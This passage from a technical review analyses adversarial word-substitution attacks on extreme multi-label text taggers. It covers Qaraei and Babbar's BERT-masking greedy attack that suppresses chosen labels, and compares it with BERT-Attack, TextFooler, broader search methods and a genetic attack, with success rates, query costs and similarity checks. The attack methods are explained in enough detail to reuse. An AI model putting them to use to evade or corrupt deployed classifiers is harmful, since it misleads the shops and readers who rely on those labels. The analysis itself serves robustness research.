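The injection formula can find only words whose absence helps the target label, and masking cannot identify words that the document lacks. These limits are part of the reason the method is poorly suited to injection.

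The masking step comes from BERT-Attack, whose formula for a single correct class is the same. TextFooler deletes the word instead.

### The greedy loop

For suppression, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Query the tagger with the original document and record the target label's score.
2. Mask each word in turn, query the tagger, and calculate the word's importance.
3. Sort the words from most to least important.
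4. Mask the next word on this ranking and run BERT on the text to get candidate replacements.
5. Put each candidate in the gap, query the tagger, and keep the candidate that lowers the target's score the most.
6. Stop if the target has left the top-k. Otherwise, go back to step 4, and give up when the attack has changed 10% of the words.

Let Sᵗ⁻¹ be the text after t−1 replacements and S_cᵗ⁻¹ the same text with candidate c in the next position. Step 5 then chooses

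$$w^t = \arg\max_c \left[ g_a(S^{t-1}) - g_a(S_c^{t-1}) \right]$$

Injection reverses the sign again. The search is greedy because it takes the largest immediate gain at each position and never undoes a choice. It ranks the words only once, at the start.

Qaraei and Babbar's loop runs BERT on the latest version of the text, so the suggestions fit the replacements already made. BERT-Attack instead leaves the original word in place and runs BERT once for the whole document. Li and colleagues left the word visible because repeated runs take more computation, and because a language model that can't see the original word may suggest words with a different meaning. If "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" fits just as well. Qaraei and Babbar's loop hides the word, so its suggestions may stray from the original meaning, and it needs one run of BERT for every word it processes.

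BERT-Attack also removes common function words from the candidates, as well as antonyms in sentiment classification tasks. The pseudocode for the XMTC attack includes neither this filtering nor the similarity check that TextFooler applies to every candidate. Qaraei and Babbar measure similarity only afterwards, when they evaluate the edited texts.

### A worked example

This example is invented. A shop's tagger puts the label *camping* in fifth place for a 20-word description of a tent, with a score of 0.62. *Hiking* is sixth with 0.45. The attacker wants to suppress *camping* and may change two words. Only three of the words affect its score when masked:

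| Masked word | Score of *camping* | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| lightweight | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| tent | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| waterproof | 0.55 | 0.07 |

"Tent" comes first in the ranking. Masking it already puts *camping* below *hiking*, but a description with a blank in it is no use to the attacker, who needs a real word. BERT suggests three:

| Replacement for "tent" | Score of *camping* | Score of *hiking* | Place of *camping* |
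|---|---|---|---|
| shelter | 0.48 | 0.46 | 5 |
| canopy | 0.41 | 0.44 | 6 |
| jacket | 0.27 | 0.52 | 6 |

"Shelter" isn't enough, because it leaves *camping* just inside the top five. "Canopy" and "jacket" both push it out. The algorithm chooses "jacket", which lowers the label's score the most, and then stops. A person would prefer "canopy", which changes the meaning much less, but step 5 doesn't take meaning into account. TextFooler instead picks the successful candidate most similar to the original text.

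If *hiking* had scored only 0.20 throughout, none of the three words would have been enough. The attack would have kept "jacket" and moved on to "waterproof", and BERT would have predicted replacements that fit "jacket". One poor replacement can therefore lead to another that is even further from the original subject.

### The shorthand article

The published example needed only one replacement. These are the eight highest-scoring labels for the shorthand article before and after "companies" took the place of "executives":

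| Place | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *language* | *language* |
| 2 | *writing* | *writing* |
| 3 | *wikipedia* | *wikipedia* |
| 4 | *typography* | *typography* |
| 5 | *shorthand* | *history* |
| 6 | *history* | *wiki* |
| 7 | *wiki* | *shorthand* |
| 8 | *linguistics* | *english* |

*History* and *wiki* each moved up one place, as one would expect if the edit mainly lowered the score of *shorthand*. *English* also replaced *linguistics* in eighth place, so the edit had some effect on other labels too. Qaraei and Babbar list the ranks without scores, so the score of *shorthand* may have dropped a long way, or it may have been barely ahead of the next labels before the edit.

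Surprisingly, the attack changed "executives", although the printed excerpt contains "shorthand" three times. The attack works down a ranking of words by importance, so either "executives" came first or no replacement for the words above it lowered the score. Repetition is a likely explanation, because masking one "shorthand" leaves the others in the text and makes each one look unimportant.

### Counting the queries

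Every masked text and every candidate costs one query to the tagger. For a document of n words, with c candidates per position and m replaced words, the attack needs about

$$n + c \cdot m$$

queries, plus one for the original scores. With 200 words and an illustrative 50 candidates, the ranking takes 200 queries and each replacement takes 50. An attack that succeeds at the first word needs 250, and one that reaches the limit of 20 words needs 1,200. Runs of BERT don't count towards this total, because the attacker can run BERT on her own computer.

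On AmazonCat-13K, the average change rate was about 2%, or five words of an average text. With 50 candidates per word, an attack takes about 500 queries. On Wikipedia-31K, ranking the words takes more queries than testing candidates, since an average article has 2,484 words. The taggers process only about the first 500 words or tokens, so an attacker who knew the cutoff could skip roughly 2,000 of the ranking queries.

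Li and colleagues found that BERT-Attack needed 454 queries per review for film reviews averaging 215 words. If ranking the words took 215 queries, the other 239 went to replacing about nine words, or about 25 queries per word. BERT-Attack can stop partway through a list of candidates once one succeeds, whereas the XMTC algorithm scores the whole list before checking whether any candidate succeeds. Longer lists make BERT-Attack more successful but add queries. When Li and colleagues dropped the candidates to which BERT assigned a low probability, the count fell to 440, and the classifier's accuracy after the attack rose from 11.4% to 12.4%.

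The ranking would be a poor investment if random words worked as well. Qaraei and Babbar tested this with a version of the suppression attack that picks the positions at random:

| Tagger and dataset | Gain in success rate from ranking (percentage points) | Change rate, random / ranked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| APLC-XLNet, Wikipedia-31K | −0.2 | 3.10 / 1.14 |
| APLC-XLNet, AmazonCat-13K | 23.9 | 3.88 / 1.95 |
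| AttentionXML, Wikipedia-31K | 18.0 | 1.78 / 0.35 |
| AttentionXML, AmazonCat-13K | 33.5 | 4.42 / 2.20 |

In the first row, the attack succeeded just as often when it chose words at random, but it had to change nearly three times as many. Ranking the words cut the change rate by roughly half or more in every row. At 50 candidates per word, skipping the ranking would save almost no queries, even in the first row. It would avoid 2,484 queries on an average article, but the attack would need about 2,400 more to replace about 49 additional words.

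### What a greedy search can miss

Masking words one at a time can underrate repeated evidence. Suppose the tent description contained "tent" twice, and masking either occurrence lowered the score of *camping* from 0.62 to 0.58, while masking both lowered it to 0.20. Each "tent" would have an importance of 0.04 and would rank below "waterproof", with 0.07. An attack limited to two words would use one replacement on "waterproof" and could not replace both occurrences of "tent". Ranking the words again after each replacement would help, because the second "tent" becomes important once the first is gone, but each new ranking of a 200-word document takes another 200 queries.

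The ranking also measures the effect of deleting a word, whereas the attack has to replace it. A very important word may have no harmful replacement, in which case testing candidates for it is wasted effort.

A less obvious weakness is that both the ranking and the choice of replacement use only the target label's score, while success depends on its rank in the top-k list. Suppose one candidate lowers *camping* to 0.35 and *hiking* to 0.30, while another lowers *camping* to 0.40 and leaves *hiking* at 0.45. The second would push *camping* off the list. The algorithm discards it and keeps the first, which gives *camping* a lower score but leaves it in fifth place. The objective that Hu and colleagues wrote for images avoids this by measuring the gap between the target and the label just outside the list. An attacker who can see both labels' scores could use it here without extra queries.

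So a failed attack doesn't prove that the document is safe. An attacker with the same candidates and limit on changes could succeed at least as often as the success rates show, and may need to replace fewer words than the change rates suggest.

### Broader searches

A broader search can find some of these missed edits, but it takes more computation. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a broader search helps by keeping the permitted replacements the same and changing only the search. Earlier papers had often introduced a new search and a new set of replacements together, so it was impossible to tell which had raised the success rate.

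The simplest alternative is a full greedy search, which tests every candidate at every position before each replacement. Beam search does the same but keeps several of the best edited texts in each round instead of one. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of edited texts, makes small random changes to them, and combines the more successful ones. Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population, but mixes each text with its own best version so far and with the best text in the population.

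The table gives their results on 1,000 Yelp reviews with a BERT classifier. WordNet is a database of English words and their synonyms, and HowNet is a database that describes words using basic units of meaning. W is the number of words, T the number of candidates per word, b the number of texts in the beam, p the population size and g the number of rounds.

| Search | Queries grow with | WordNet, success (%) / queries | HowNet, success (%) / queries |
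|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy with ranking | W·T | 55.3 / 232 | 92.3 / 344 |
| Full greedy | W²·T | 63.2 / 1,480 | 93.2 / 3,668 |
| Beam, b = 8 | b·W²·T | 67.3 / 9,674 | 95.6 / 19,810 |
| Genetic | g·p·T | 62.1 / 8,257 | 89.3 / 11,015 |
| Particle swarm | g·p·W·T | 74.9 / 28,971 | 96.6 / 62,346 |

With WordNet, particle swarm optimisation had a success rate on reviews about 20 percentage points higher than the ranked search, but it needed 125 times as many queries. Switching the ranked search from WordNet to HowNet raised its success rate by 37 points for about 110 extra queries. The two settings also used different similarity checks, so the change of database doesn't account for the whole difference, but the choice of permitted replacements clearly affected success more than the choice of search method. This is relevant to the XMTC attack, which limits replacements very loosely because it accepts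 any word BERT suggests.

Across 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and replacement set, the genetic algorithm used more queries than the beam search in 11 and had a higher success rate in only one.

The broader greedy searches produced smaller edits. On reviews that every method attacked successfully with WordNet, the ranked search changed 9.0% of the words, the full greedy search 4.8% and the beam search 4.5%. Yoo and colleagues still recommend the ranked search for anything longer than a few sentences, because the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while the other two need a number that grows with the square of the length. For a 200-word document with 50 candidates per word, a full greedy search would need 10,000 queries for the first replacement alone. Qaraei and Babbar's choice therefore looks sensible for encyclopedia articles and product descriptions,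 although Yoo and colleagues tested only classifiers with two or three classes, which judged either sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another.

### An evolutionary attack from 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) has since reported a more favourable result for evolutionary search, again outside XMTC. It proposes a genetic algorithm called GAversary. Each member of the population is a list of word replacements, such as replacing the second word of a sentence with "apples". The starting members have up to five random replacements each. To make a new member, the algorithm chooses two parents, favouring those closer to fooling the classifier, and copies each of their replacements with a probability of 50%. It then picks a random word, finds candidate replacements whose word vectors suit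 the four words on either side, and keeps the one that moves the classifier's output furthest towards an error.

The choice of words is deliberately random because a search that follows a ranking can get stuck where no single replacement helps, even though a combination would. A population can contain combinations of replacements that seem useless individually, and the repeated "tent" depends on such a combination.

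Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, which ranks words by gradient and replaces them with synonyms. These are the results against BERT on short film reviews (MR) and news topics (AG's News):

| Attack | MR: accuracy after attack / change rate (%) | MR: queries | AG's News: accuracy after attack / change rate (%) | AG's News: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.2 / – | – | 95.1 / – | – |
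| A2T | 59.8 / 12.0 | 18 | 82.9 / 7.7 | 27 |
| BAE | 36.5 / 13.7 | 63 | 81.6 / 7.3 | 123 |
| GAversary | 19.5 / 20.7 | 133 | 73.2 / 12.3 | 218 |

GAversary did the most damage on both datasets, but the comparison has the flaw Yoo and colleagues had described. GAversary doesn't constrain part of speech or similarity to the original text, so its wider choice of words could account for much of the gain. It also changed more words, averaging above 10% on both datasets, and Qaraei and Babbar's limit would have ruled out many of its edits. The paper reports its settings inconsistently, with a population of 60 and a maximum of 20 generations in the description of the method, but a population of 20 and a maximum of 30 generations in the list of settings.

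The search itself does not require a small number of classes. An attacker could measure success by the gap between the scores of the target label and the label in sixth place, which would also take rival labels into account. Document length is the harder problem. If a starting member changes the words in five random positions, the chance that it changes both copies of a repeated word is 1 in 19 for a 20-word film review and 1 in 1,990 for a 200-word document. A random start would therefore seldom change both copies in texts of the length that XMTC taggers usually process.

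## Suppressing a label: success rates and the weakness of rare labels

The greedy search pushed the target label out of the top five in more than 84% of attacks against both taggers and on both datasets. Qaraei and Babbar ran it on about 1,000 documents for each combination of tagger and dataset. Every target was a true label that the tagger had returned before the attack.

Qaraei and Babbar selected the target labels so that rare ones count as much in the results as common ones, rather than sampling at random from the labels that the tagger returns. They sorted the labels by number of training documents and grouped neighbouring frequencies into bins. Each bin had to contain at least 100 labels on Wikipedia-31K, or 400 on AmazonCat-13K, that the tagger had predicted correctly for at least one document. They then drew the same number of documents from every bin.

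| Tagger and dataset | Success, ranked words (%) | Success, random words (%) | Change rate, ranked / random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APLC-XLNet, Wikipedia-31K | 89.94 | 90.12 | 1.14 / 3.10 |
| APLC-XLNet, AmazonCat-13K | 85.12 | 61.23 | 1.95 / 3.88 |
| AttentionXML, Wikipedia-31K | 96.66 | 78.70 | 0.35 / 1.78 |
| AttentionXML, AmazonCat-13K | 84.40 | 50.93 | 2.20 / 4.42 |

The smallest change rate, 0.35%, is about nine words in an average Wikipedia-31K article, or fewer than two if Qaraei and Babbar counted only the 500 words that AttentionXML processes. They don't specify which length they used. Either way, the edits are small compared with those of TextFooler, which changed between 6% and 22% of the words to fool BERT on single-label tasks. A likely reason is that TextFooler has to move another class into first place, whereas suppression only has to move a label below fifth place.

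Attacks can also have high success rates when the label set is small. Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, report success rates above 98% against multi-label toxicity detectors with six labels.

### Why Wikipedia labels are easier to remove

Both taggers dropped the target label from their top five more often on Wikipedia-31K than on AmazonCat-13K, by 5 points for APLC-XLNet and 12 for AttentionXML. Qaraei and Babbar don't explain the difference, but the number of true labels per document probably contributes to it. An average Wikipedia article has more than eighteen true labels, so the label in sixth place is often also true and has a fairly high score, and the target only has to fall below it. An average Amazon product has about five, so the sixth label is more often a wrong one with a low score.

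Suppose a tagger gives each of a product's five true categories a probability of 0.9 and every other category 0.02 or less. An edit that cut the target's probability by 90%, to 0.09, would leave it in fifth place. The same cut would almost certainly remove a label from a Wikipedia list where the sixth label had a probability of 0.3.

The probabilities fit this account. When Qaraei and Babbar set the change rate to 2%, the target's probability on Wikipedia-31K fell by an average of 0.27 for APLC-XLNet and 0.34 for AttentionXML. On AmazonCat-13K, the average drops were 0.55 and 0.57. A probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so the Amazon targets must have started at 0.55 or higher on average. Most targets on both datasets lost at least 80% of their probability, which suggests that the Wikipedia targets started much lower, perhaps at 0.3 or 0.4.

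### How well random words do

At each randomly chosen position, the attack still tries BERT's suggestions and keeps the most harmful one. It removed about half of the targets from AttentionXML's lists on AmazonCat-13K, which is a lot for an attack that doesn't pick out the important words. Raja and Tuwani used a random control to imitate ordinary typos in hospital records, and concluded from its small effect that their model was fairly robust to natural noise. The random rates for XMTC don't show whether the models are robust to natural noise, because people who reword a product description don't choose each word to harm the model's predictions.

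The change rates understate the value of ranking the words because they are averaged only over successful attacks, and the random attack succeeded on fewer documents, presumably the easier ones. On AmazonCat-13K, the random attack removed 61% of the targets from APLC-XLNet's lists, changing 3.88% of the words on average. The ranked attack removed 85% of the targets with half as many changes, including many targets that the random attack had failed to remove.

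Ranking did not raise the success rate against APLC-XLNet on Wikipedia-31K, where the ranked and random attacks both reached 90%. The random attack did so well there because this pairing combines the easier dataset to attack with the easier tagger. Random edits succeeded about 28 percentage points more often on Wikipedia-31K than on AmazonCat-13K, whichever tagger they targeted. They also succeeded 10 or 11 points more often against APLC-XLNet than against AttentionXML, on either dataset.

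The length of the articles may explain much of the dataset's share. The 10% limit on changes allows about 248 replacements in an average article, or about 50 if only the words the tagger processes count, compared with about 25 in an average product text. With so many attempts, a random search will probably find enough useful words, so ranking mainly reduces the number of edits needed.

The taggers' designs may explain the rest. AttentionXML weights words separately for each label, so a label's score may depend on a few words that a random choice usually misses. APLC-XLNet uses a single document vector, which a change almost anywhere in the text can shift. This difference would also explain why the ranked attack needs so few changes against AttentionXML on Wikipedia-31K. Qaraei and Babbar didn't test this explanation, and the change rates on AmazonCat-13K don't support it, because the ranked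 attack needed slightly more changes there against AttentionXML than against APLC-XLNet.

About 10% of the targets survived both versions of the attack on APLC-XLNet. Some may be labels that the tagger returns for nearly any article, such as *wiki* and *wikipedia*.

### Rare labels drop out more often

To compare rare and common labels, Qaraei and Babbar ran a larger experiment with 200 documents per frequency bin on Wikipedia-31K and 600 per bin on AmazonCat-13K. The label still had to leave the top five with under 10% of the words changed, but success now also required a USE similarity above 0.8 between the edited text and the original. A score above 0.8 may not guarantee that the edit preserves the meaning.

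The success rate was highest for the rarest labels and lowest for the most common ones, with a gap of more than 30 percentage points for both taggers on both datasets. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, because chance could plausibly produce a difference of only about ten points between two bins of 200 documents each, or about six points with 600 documents each. Qaraei and Babbar found the same trend when they repeated the experiment with the top three and the top seven labels.

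The stricter definition probably widens the gap. Removing a label with one replacement leaves the text almost identical to the original, while removing one that takes ten may change the text too much to pass the similarity test. Under the looser definition, only 3.34% of attacks on AttentionXML failed on Wikipedia-31K. At that failure rate, the most common bin could trail the rarest by 30 points only if there were at least nine bins and every failure were in the most common one. The gap therefore reflects how many words the attack has to change as well as whether it can remove the label.

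The gap also affects how to read the overall published success rates, which come from an even draw of rare and common labels. They are probably too high for a typical returned label and too low for a rare one. Suppose an attack removed 95% of rare targets and 65% of common ones. An even draw would give a success rate of 80%. If four out of five labels the tagger returned were common, the rate for a label picked from its lists would be 71%.

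The tagger had correctly predicted every rare label targeted in this experiment. Taggers miss many rare labels, and an attacker can't suppress a label that the tagger didn't predict. The finding applies to the rare labels that a tagger gets right, which are also the ones that make a tagger with a large label set worth having.

### What might make rare labels weak

A rare label may start closer to the cut-off. Taggers tend to give rare labels low scores, so one that reaches the top five may only just make it, and almost any edit that lowers its score would remove it. Alternatively, its score may depend on one or two words, as Raja and Tuwani expected of rare medical codes. Having few training documents could cause both problems, so it isn't a competing explanation.

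The preprint prints six edits that removed a rare label by changing one word:

| Tagger | Target label | Replacement | Place before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| APLC-XLNet | *selinux* | "feature" → "system" | 5 / 7 |
| APLC-XLNet | *chair mats* | "mat" → "Mat" | 5 / 6 |
| APLC-XLNet | *corrosion & rust inhibitors* | "steel" → "iron" | 4 / 6 |
| AttentionXML | *morte* | "death" → "deaths" | 4 / 6 |
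| AttentionXML | *motion-activated switches* | "sensor" → "camera" | 5 / 6 |
| AttentionXML | *trim kits* | "sharp" → "acute" | 4 / 6 |

Some of the replaced words look like keywords, such as "sensor" for a motion-activated switch and "death" for *morte*, which is Italian for "death". The *chair mats* edit changed only the case of one letter, so APLC-XLNet evidently treats "mat" and "Mat" differently.

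The keyword explanation fits other edits poorly. After the edits, the article on SELinux, a security system for Linux, still contained the name "SELinux", and the product text for the trim kit still contained "trim kit". Both texts kept the plainest evidence for the label but lost the label after a change to a word that a person would hardly connect with it ("Sharp" is the brand of oven that the kit fits). That is what one would expect of a label so close to the cut-off that a small change in scores can remove it. All six targets started in fourth or fifth place, as *shorthand* did in the article on Gregg shorthand. However, Qaraei and Babbar chose these examples to show one-word edits to rare labels and print no matching set for common labels, so the sample can't establish how often either mechanism operates.

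The larger experiment can't separate them either. It shows that success varies with frequency even among correctly predicted labels, so taggers' mistakes on rare labels can't be the only reason those labels look weak. The repeats with the top three and top seven don't show whether the cut-off matters, because their targets were chosen from inside the top three or top seven, and a rare label could be just as close to the new cut-off as to the old one.

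One result suggests that the number of training documents is not the only reason rare labels are easier to suppress. When Qaraei and Babbar retrained the taggers on the same documents with a loss that gives rare labels more weight, those labels became harder to suppress. Qaraei and Babbar attribute part of the improvement to higher scores, so the starting score appears to be at least part of the cause.

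A direct test would compare rare and common target labels that start with the same score lead over the sixth-ranked label. If the gap in success rates disappeared, closeness to the cut-off would explain it. If the gap remained, the next step would be to check whether rare labels have one very important word while common labels have many moderately important ones. Neither comparison would need more queries to the tagger, because the attack already computes the scores and word importances.

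### From fifth place to sixth

An attack counts as a success if the target drops from fifth place to sixth. This change could be trivial, since a service that showed ten labels would still show the target. Qaraei and Babbar raise this problem and respond by measuring, regardless of rank, how far the target's probability falls when the attack changes 2% of the words. In most attacks, it fell by 80 to 100%. They add that the other labels' probabilities barely changed on average, so a fall this large should also move the target down many places.

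These large falls in probability are good evidence that an attacker can push a label well below the top-five cutoff. They are weaker evidence about the attacks in the table of success rates, which stop as soon as the target leaves the top five. Qaraei and Babbar chose to change 2% of the words because that was close to the change rates of the successful attacks. This is true on AmazonCat-13K, where the rates were 1.95% and 2.20%, but on Wikipedia-31K the successful attacks changed only 1.14% of the words for APLC-XLNet and 0.35% for AttentionXML. At 2%, the attack on AttentionXML makes nearly six times as many changes as it needed on average, and the extra changes may be what causes the large falls in probability.

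A large fall in probability doesn't always mean a large fall in rank. If a product has five confident categories and nothing else above 0.02, its target could lose 90% of its probability and keep the same rank. In a document with many labels of middling probability, the same loss could drop the target dozens of places. The study doesn't report average ranks before and after the attack, which would have answered the objection more directly. In the six one-word examples, every target ended in sixth or seventh place.

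Like Hu and colleagues' image attacks, this attack stops once the label is just outside the list. It may overshoot a little more than they do, since it chooses the most harmful word at each step and can't make half a replacement. If a shop shows five categories and never uses the rest, a label ranked sixth is as hidden as one ranked six-hundredth, but the margin matters if the number shown varies. An attacker who wanted a safer margin could keep replacing words after the label had left the list, and the results at 2% suggest that this would usually work.

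### What happens to the other labels

A suppression attack that scrambled the whole list would be easy to spot. Qaraei and Babbar use two measures of how much an attack disturbs the labels it wasn't aimed at. The simpler one, Overlap@5, is the share of the other four labels that stay in the top five after a successful attack:

$$\text{Overlap@}k = \frac{\left|\hat{Y}_k(S') \cap \hat{Y}_k(S)\right|}{k-1}$$

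The denominator is k − 1 because the target has left the list. In the shorthand article, *language*, *writing*, *wikipedia* and *typography* all stayed, so Overlap@5 is 4/4, or 100%.

Overlap@5 ignores the order of the labels, so they also compute a version of nDCG called nDCG-it. It leaves out the target and compares the new order of all the remaining labels with the old one. The tagger's original probabilities take the place of the human tags:

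$$\text{nDCG-it} = \frac{\sum_i \left(2^{p_{r'(i)}} - 1\right)/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_i \left(2^{p_{r(i)}} - 1\right)/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here r(i) is the label in place i before the edit, r′(i) is the label in that place afterwards, and p is a label's probability for the original document. If the order of the other labels doesn't change, the value is 1, or 100%.

The table gives both measures, along with precision before and after the attack. The "other labels lost" column is calculated from Overlap@5, and all other figures are percentages.

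| Tagger and dataset | P@1 | P@3 | P@5 | Overlap@5 | Other labels lost, out of four | nDCG-it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APLC-XLNet, Wikipedia-31K | 91.39 → 86.02 | 84.61 → 75.55 | 78.40 → 65.38 | 88.00 | 0.48 | 97.44 |
| APLC-XLNet, AmazonCat-13K | 97.94 → 86.37 | 95.03 → 74.09 | 85.63 → 58.62 | 76.57 | 0.94 | 90.44 |
| AttentionXML, Wikipedia-31K | 90.07 → 85.55 | 84.36 → 75.87 | 77.71 → 65.92 | 88.12 | 0.48 | 97.54 |
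| AttentionXML, AmazonCat-13K | 97.05 → 86.28 | 93.80 → 75.19 | 85.94 → 61.65 | 80.83 | 0.77 | 93.33 |

Qaraei and Babbar conclude that the attacks are highly unnoticeable. This seems reasonable for Wikipedia-31K, at least for the list of labels. An attack removes an average of about 0.5 other labels from the list, and the rest stay in nearly the same order.

On AmazonCat-13K, the description understates how much the attack changes other labels. APLC-XLNet's P@5 fell by 27 points, from 85.63% to 58.62%. Removing the target, one label out of five, explains at most 20 of those points, so the loss of other true labels must explain the remaining seven or more. The overlap of 76.57% means that, on average, nearly one of the other four labels also left the list, for a total of almost two changes. Even if every label that left had been true, fewer than a third of the new labels could be true. An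 attacked product typically loses the category the attacker chose, often loses another, and gains at least one that probably doesn't apply.

On Wikipedia-31K, P@5 fell by only 12 or 13 points, although removing the target would lower it by 20 if no true label took its place. True labels from further down the list must have filled some of the open places, at least 35 for every 100 documents with APLC-XLNet and at least 41 with AttentionXML. Because the articles have many true labels outside the top five, precision understates the attack's effect. P@1 is also hard to interpret, because a drop could mean that the attack removed its target from first place or that it displaced a different correct label as a side effect.

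The attacked documents aren't typical. APLC-XLNet's P@5 on them was 85.63% before the attack, compared with 65% to 68%, depending on the source, on the whole AmazonCat-13K test set. Choosing a label first and then a document that has it favours documents with many labels, which give each of the top five predictions more true labels to match. A product with two true categories has only one other correct label to lose, so the side effects on ordinary products could differ.

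nDCG-it can stay high even when an edit moves a label far down the ranking, so the values are less reassuring than they seem. Suppose that, excluding the target, three labels have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and all the others are close to zero. If an edit moves the third label down to tenth place and leaves the other two where they were, the tagger has lost a label that it had predicted with fair confidence. nDCG-it is still 0.93, about the same as the AttentionXML average on AmazonCat-13K.

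### Why the average change looks so small

Qaraei and Babbar also report how changing 2% of the words affected labels other than the target. For APLC-XLNet on AmazonCat-13K, the probabilities of these labels changed by an average of 0.00018, compared with 0.55 for the target. The target's change was about 3,000 times as large, which suggests the attack is very precise.

But the average covers 13,329 labels, and almost all of them have nothing to do with the product. The tagger gives a tent practically no chance of belonging under *sheet music* before the edit or after it. Thousands of such labels add almost nothing to the total change and still count in the denominator. Multiplying the average by the number of labels gives back the total:

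$$13{,}329 \times 0.00018 \approx 2.4$$

The other labels' probabilities therefore changed by at least 2.4 in total, more than four times the change in the target's. The true total is larger if the published average lets rises and falls cancel out. A total of 2.4 could come from four related categories losing 0.6 each or from thousands of tiny shifts that affect nobody, and the average would be the same in both cases. A single category that fell from 0.6 to zero would add only 0.000045 to the average.

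Wikipedia-31K has more than twice as many labels as AmazonCat-13K, so a small average can correspond to an even larger total change. For APLC-XLNet, the average of 0.00014 corresponds to a total change of about 4.3, compared with a fall of 0.27 for the target. Much of the total change probably occurs in labels outside the top five, because the top-five lists changed less than on AmazonCat-13K.

Suppressing one label can be expected to affect related labels, because they depend on the same words. Replacing "tent" in a product description removes evidence for *camping*, *hiking* and *outdoor recreation*. The attack doesn't prevent this because it uses only the target's score. An attacker could reject any replacement that pushes another label off the list. This would take no extra queries per candidate, since each query already returns the necessary scores, but it would leave fewer replacements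 to choose from and could lower the success rate. Qaraei and Babbar didn't try it.

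## Whether the edited text still deserves the label

More than 84% of the suppression attacks pushed the target label out of the top five, but this is an error only if the label is still correct for the edited text. If an edit turns a tent listing into a description of a jacket, *camping* may no longer apply, so dropping it would be correct. The success rates also count any such cases, so the share of real errors could be lower.

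It is least certain that the edited text still deserves its label when the label is rare. If the tagger relies on one keyword to assign such a label, a person may do so too, because a short product text may mention the relevant feature only once. The first word that the attack replaces is then often the one that justifies the label. A common label such as *books* usually has support from many words, so replacing one seldom makes it wrong. Relying on a single word would therefore make a rare label easier to remove, but also make its removal more likely to be correct.

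### Words that fit but mean something else

The XMTC attack hides the original word before BERT suggests replacements, which adds to the risk that the edited text no longer deserves its label. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) took news articles that TextFooler had altered, masked the words it had replaced, and sorted BERT's top 30 suggestions using WordNet. On average, only 0.08 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, or about one for every twelve lists. Another 0.36 were synonyms in the wrong sense, 0.57 were other forms of the same word, and 0.06 were antonyms. The remaining 29 or so were none of these. When BERT could see the original word, the number of correct synonyms rose only to 0.14. The XMTC attack then picks the suggestion that most harms the label prediction, which is unlikely to be a synonym even when the list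 contains one.

Chiang and Lee treat nearly every word that isn't a synonym as invalid, which is too strict for tagging. The article on Gregg shorthand deserves the label *shorthand* whether it says "companies" or "executives", though the two words aren't synonyms. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that a synonym can also change the correct label. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage, but could change its correct label from Modern to Early Modern English. An overall judgement of meaning is therefore only indirect evidence of whether the target label still applies, which is what matters for a tagger.

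### The published one-word edits

The preprint shows each original word followed by its replacement, while the journal version shows only the edited text. The two versions agree on which word replaced which in every edit. For example, the journal's light-switch listing contains "occupancy camera", so the attack replaced "sensor" with "camera".

That edit is the most doubtful of the six. The target label was *motion-activated switches*, and the original listing describes a "passive infrared wall switch occupancy sensor". The occupancy sensor makes the switch motion-activated by detecting people in a room. The edited listing still contains "passive infrared wall switch" and "single pole and 3-way", a wiring term for switches, so an electrician would probably keep the label. Someone with less knowledge might file the product under cameras. The label is still true of the device, but the tagger's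 only input is the text, and the edit removed the clearest evidence for the label.

The label *corrosion & rust inhibitors* still fits the text after "steel" is changed to "iron", because iron rusts too and the text still contains "Rust Converter" and "flash-rusting". A metalworker might notice the edit, since it turns the standard term "mild steel" into "mild iron", which isn't one.

In the SELinux article, "a Linux feature" became "a Linux system". This is slightly less accurate, since SELinux is a part of Linux, but the article still clearly deserves the label *selinux*.

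The other three labels also still apply. Capitalizing "Mat" doesn't change the fact that the product is a chair mat. "Deaths" adds a grammatical error, but the article is still about suicide and deserves the label *morte*. Replacing the brand name "Sharp" with "acute" makes the listing less useful to a shopper, but the product is still a trim kit.

Five of the six suppressions are therefore clear errors by the tagger, as is the suppression of *shorthand*. But these hand-picked one-word edits are weak evidence of how common such errors are. The average successful attack on AmazonCat-13K changed about five words, and neither version of the paper includes an example of an edit that large.

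### What USE similarity can detect

Qaraei and Babbar report no human judgement of the edited texts in either version of their paper. They check the texts only by change rate and USE similarity, and the limitations they list concern the value of k and the number of target labels. Jin and colleagues, whose method they follow, had two people complete each judging task for TextFooler.

A simplified encoder helps to explain why whole-text similarity is a weak check on long documents. Suppose that it averages the vectors of the words in a text, and that these vectors have equal length and are all at right angles to one another. If an edit replaces m of n different words with new ones, the cosine similarity is

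$$\cos(S, S') = \frac{n-m}{n} = 1 - \frac{m}{n}$$

Replacing one word gives a score of 0.93 in a 15-word passage, 0.996 in a 247-word product text and 0.9996 in a 2,484-word article. The score falls below 0.8 only if an edit replaces more than a fifth of the words, and the attack can replace at most a tenth.

The real encoder is more complex and can react much more strongly. Qaraei and Babbar report average similarities of 0.67 to 0.83 for the ranked suppression attack. They seem to have counted failed attacks as zero, because two of their injection experiments average 0.00 even though the edits changed less than 8% of the words. If so, dividing by the success rates gives successful suppressions an average of 0.79 to 0.86. With or without this correction, the average on AmazonCat-13K is no higher than about 0.80. Many of the edits behind the main success rates would therefore probably have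 failed the 0.8 threshold, which they applied only when comparing rare and common labels.

The similarity threshold can filter out an edit that moves the whole text towards another subject, but it can't show that a particular label still applies, because the score doesn't depend on the target label. Replacing "sensor" in the switch listing gives the same score for every label, although the edit matters a great deal for *motion-activated switches* and not at all for a label such as *electrical*.

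TextFooler reduces the problem of length by comparing only the replaced word and the seven words on either side. But Chiang and Lee found that sentence-encoder checks often fail to detect invalid replacements. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla text, warns that its encoder can overestimate how well very short texts keep their meaning, and that human checks are still necessary.

### When people set the limits

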